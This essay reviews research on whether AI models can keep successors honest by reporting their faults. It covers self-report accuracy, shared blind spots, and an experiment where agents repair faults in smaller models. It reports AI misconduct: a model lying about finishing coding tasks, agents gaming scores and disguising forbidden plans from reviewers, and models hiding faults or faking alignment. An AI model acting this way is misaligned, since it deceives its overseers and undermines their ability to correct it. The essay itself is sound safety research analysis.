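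These two studies measured harmfulness, and neither establishes whether the models that denied being harmful were lying or mistaken. The models that admitted it may not have examined themselves. Weckauff and colleagues point out that a model playing a malicious character would call itself malicious to stay in character.

False alarms are another problem. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that an ordinary Llama chat model with 70 billion parameters falsely confessed on 4 of 22 questions about things like hidden objectives. Developers who acted on those confessions would have tried to fix faults that didn't exist.

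It may be possible to tell accurate self-reports from inaccurate ones. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found that sustained fine-tuning on a decision task could teach models to report the preferences they had learned, without any training on self-reports. The computations behind the decision and the report were more alike in models that reported accurately than in the others. A developer might use that similarity to decide which self-reports to trust, though so far it has worked only in a restricted setting and for preferences, not faults.

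### Shared blind spots

A predecessor is least likely to report the faults its successor inherited from it, but the formulas assume that it is equally likely to report any fault. A model that denies the events in Xinjiang, for example, might well fail to report the same denials in its successor's answers.

Suppose, at the extreme, that a predecessor never reports dishonesty in situations where it is dishonest itself. It can then report only the faults that copying introduced, a share *h* − *rh* of all situations, and

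*h*′ = *rh* + *q*(*h* − *rh*) = *h*[1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*)]

With *r* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.5, each model is 95% as honest as the one before. Repair halves the loss in each generation but can't reverse it. After ten generations, 60% of the original honesty remains, compared with 35% without repair. There is no longer a basin of attraction in which honesty recovers. Honesty can recover from a poor start only if a model that is honest in some situations helps expose dishonesty in others.

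Models can expose their own lies to some extent, as the censored Chinese models did when asked to judge their own answers. However, someone has to ask for that judgment.

Shared blind spots also make agreement between AI agents look like stronger evidence than it is. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a chain in which each generation of agents helps people judge whether the next is safe. Agents that share weights, data and training will tend to make the same mistakes. If five checks each miss a fault 20% of the time and their errors are independent, all five will miss it in about one case in 3,000. If they always miss it for the same reason, all five will miss it in one case in five.

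### Good intentions, bad training

Bowkis and colleagues don't assume that the agents are sabotaging anything. Much alignment research has no clear test of success, and people judge it badly. An agent trained for human approval will learn to avoid the errors that reviewers catch, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model that it is in a test. (Current agents also fall short of the honest starting point. Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 lied about finishing impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples.)

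A predecessor's intentions therefore determine only part of what its successor inherits. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a test question about what a model would try to pass on. A model designing its successor must choose between making it genuinely follow the official specification and making it serve the model's own values while appearing to follow the specification. An honest model should reject the second option because it involves deceiving the evaluators. But the question only measures what a model says it would do, and a dishonest model could also choose the first option.

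A predecessor can pass on traits without meaning to, as when student models picked up a love of owls from lists of numbers. Even a predecessor that wants an honest successor could teach it to guess, because the predecessor knows more than the successor does. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also raise the possibility that choosing training tasks only because they improve a model's coding could gradually erode its safety. The basin argument is about what a predecessor tries to do, so it gives no reason to expect protection from an effect that neither the predecessor nor its developers have noticed.

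### From report to repair

A report helps only if someone acts on it, and developers sometimes don't. For example, xAI reportedly released a coding model that failed the company's own honesty threshold. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* expresses doubt that companies will devote much of their AI labour to alignment when they could use it to advance capabilities.

Redwood Research thinks keeping successors trustworthy could take anywhere from a negligible fraction of the work needed to make them more capable to ten times as much. It still tentatively gives the AIs a better than 90% chance of managing the risks, given a good start and a lead of about a month over other dangers.

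Gillen is much more pessimistic, because he expects the loop to run out of visible faults. He compares it to building a cargo ship when you can test it only on a lake. You would soon fix the leaks, but you couldn't learn how the hull would hold up in an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The storm corresponds to the AI's situation after it has run many research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own aims. During testing, the AI and its developers can only speculate about that situation. Training against the faults they do find may also teach the model to hide them.

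In the model's terms, *q* would start high and then collapse. The trivia models are a small example of a repair that reduced the evidence of a fault more than the fault itself, because their self-ratings improved more than their behaviour did.

A commenter asked Gillen why an AI couldn't flag such problems as it began to meet them. Gillen agreed that this could work for gradual changes, such as the AI coming to think that its overseer knew less than it did. But he expects many changes to be sudden, because a mind that notices it doesn't endorse a habit can drop it at once. The commenter replied that people often lose their religion in stages, with plenty of warning. Neither side has much evidence beyond analogies with people. Gillen's argument is strongest for future systems that redesign themselves, and weaker for everyday honesty, such as whether a model reports a failed test, because developers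 can still find many faults of that kind.

### One turn of the loop

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the closest experiment so far. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten faults in small open-weight models, one fault at a time. The faults included lying under pressure and concealing uncertainty.

Each agent proposed a training method, trained the target model for about half an hour, and received the target's scores on several benchmarks without seeing the test questions. The agents were not allowed to train the target on their own writing or on a stronger model's. This restriction separates repair from copying, because the agents could improve the target's honesty only by finding a training method that worked without such text. About three-quarters of their methods used the target's own outputs.

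For each of the ten faults, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never optimised for. The best method for the deception fault also worked in simulated multi-turn conversations and on a model 4.5 times as large.

Chen and colleagues then had a slightly weaker model repair a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet been through most of its alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best contained only about 2,400 examples, and the model trained on it scored 65% on an audit covering all ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The combined score mixes honesty with traits such as resistance to jailbreaks, so it doesn't show how much more honest the model became.

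This is good evidence that a predecessor can make repairs when people have already identified the fault and can measure it, but it doesn't test the whole loop. The researchers chose the ten faults rather than relying on a model to report its own. The repaired model didn't then repair a successor, and Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

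The result also did not depend on the agents being honest. Of 1,601 proposed methods, 39 involved cheating. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Monitoring caught these attempts, and none became a reported result. Benchmarks and monitors played much of the role that the predecessor's honesty has in the basin argument.

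Direct tests of the basin are even rarer. Max Harms, who has proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal, told Robert Wiblin that essentially no empirical work had followed. *Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* proposes checking whether models would accept changes that made them more honest and resist changes that made them more deceptive. The post concludes, from differences in 22 models' self-reports, that alignment is something developers train for, not a state models would reach by themselves. Self-reports are weak evidence either way, because they show what models say they want, not what they would do to a successor.

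A proper test would start several chains of models from predecessors that differ in honesty, have each predecessor report its successor's faults, and correct only the faults it reports. If the basin exists, the less honest chains should catch up in honesty over several generations, while control chains without reports should not.
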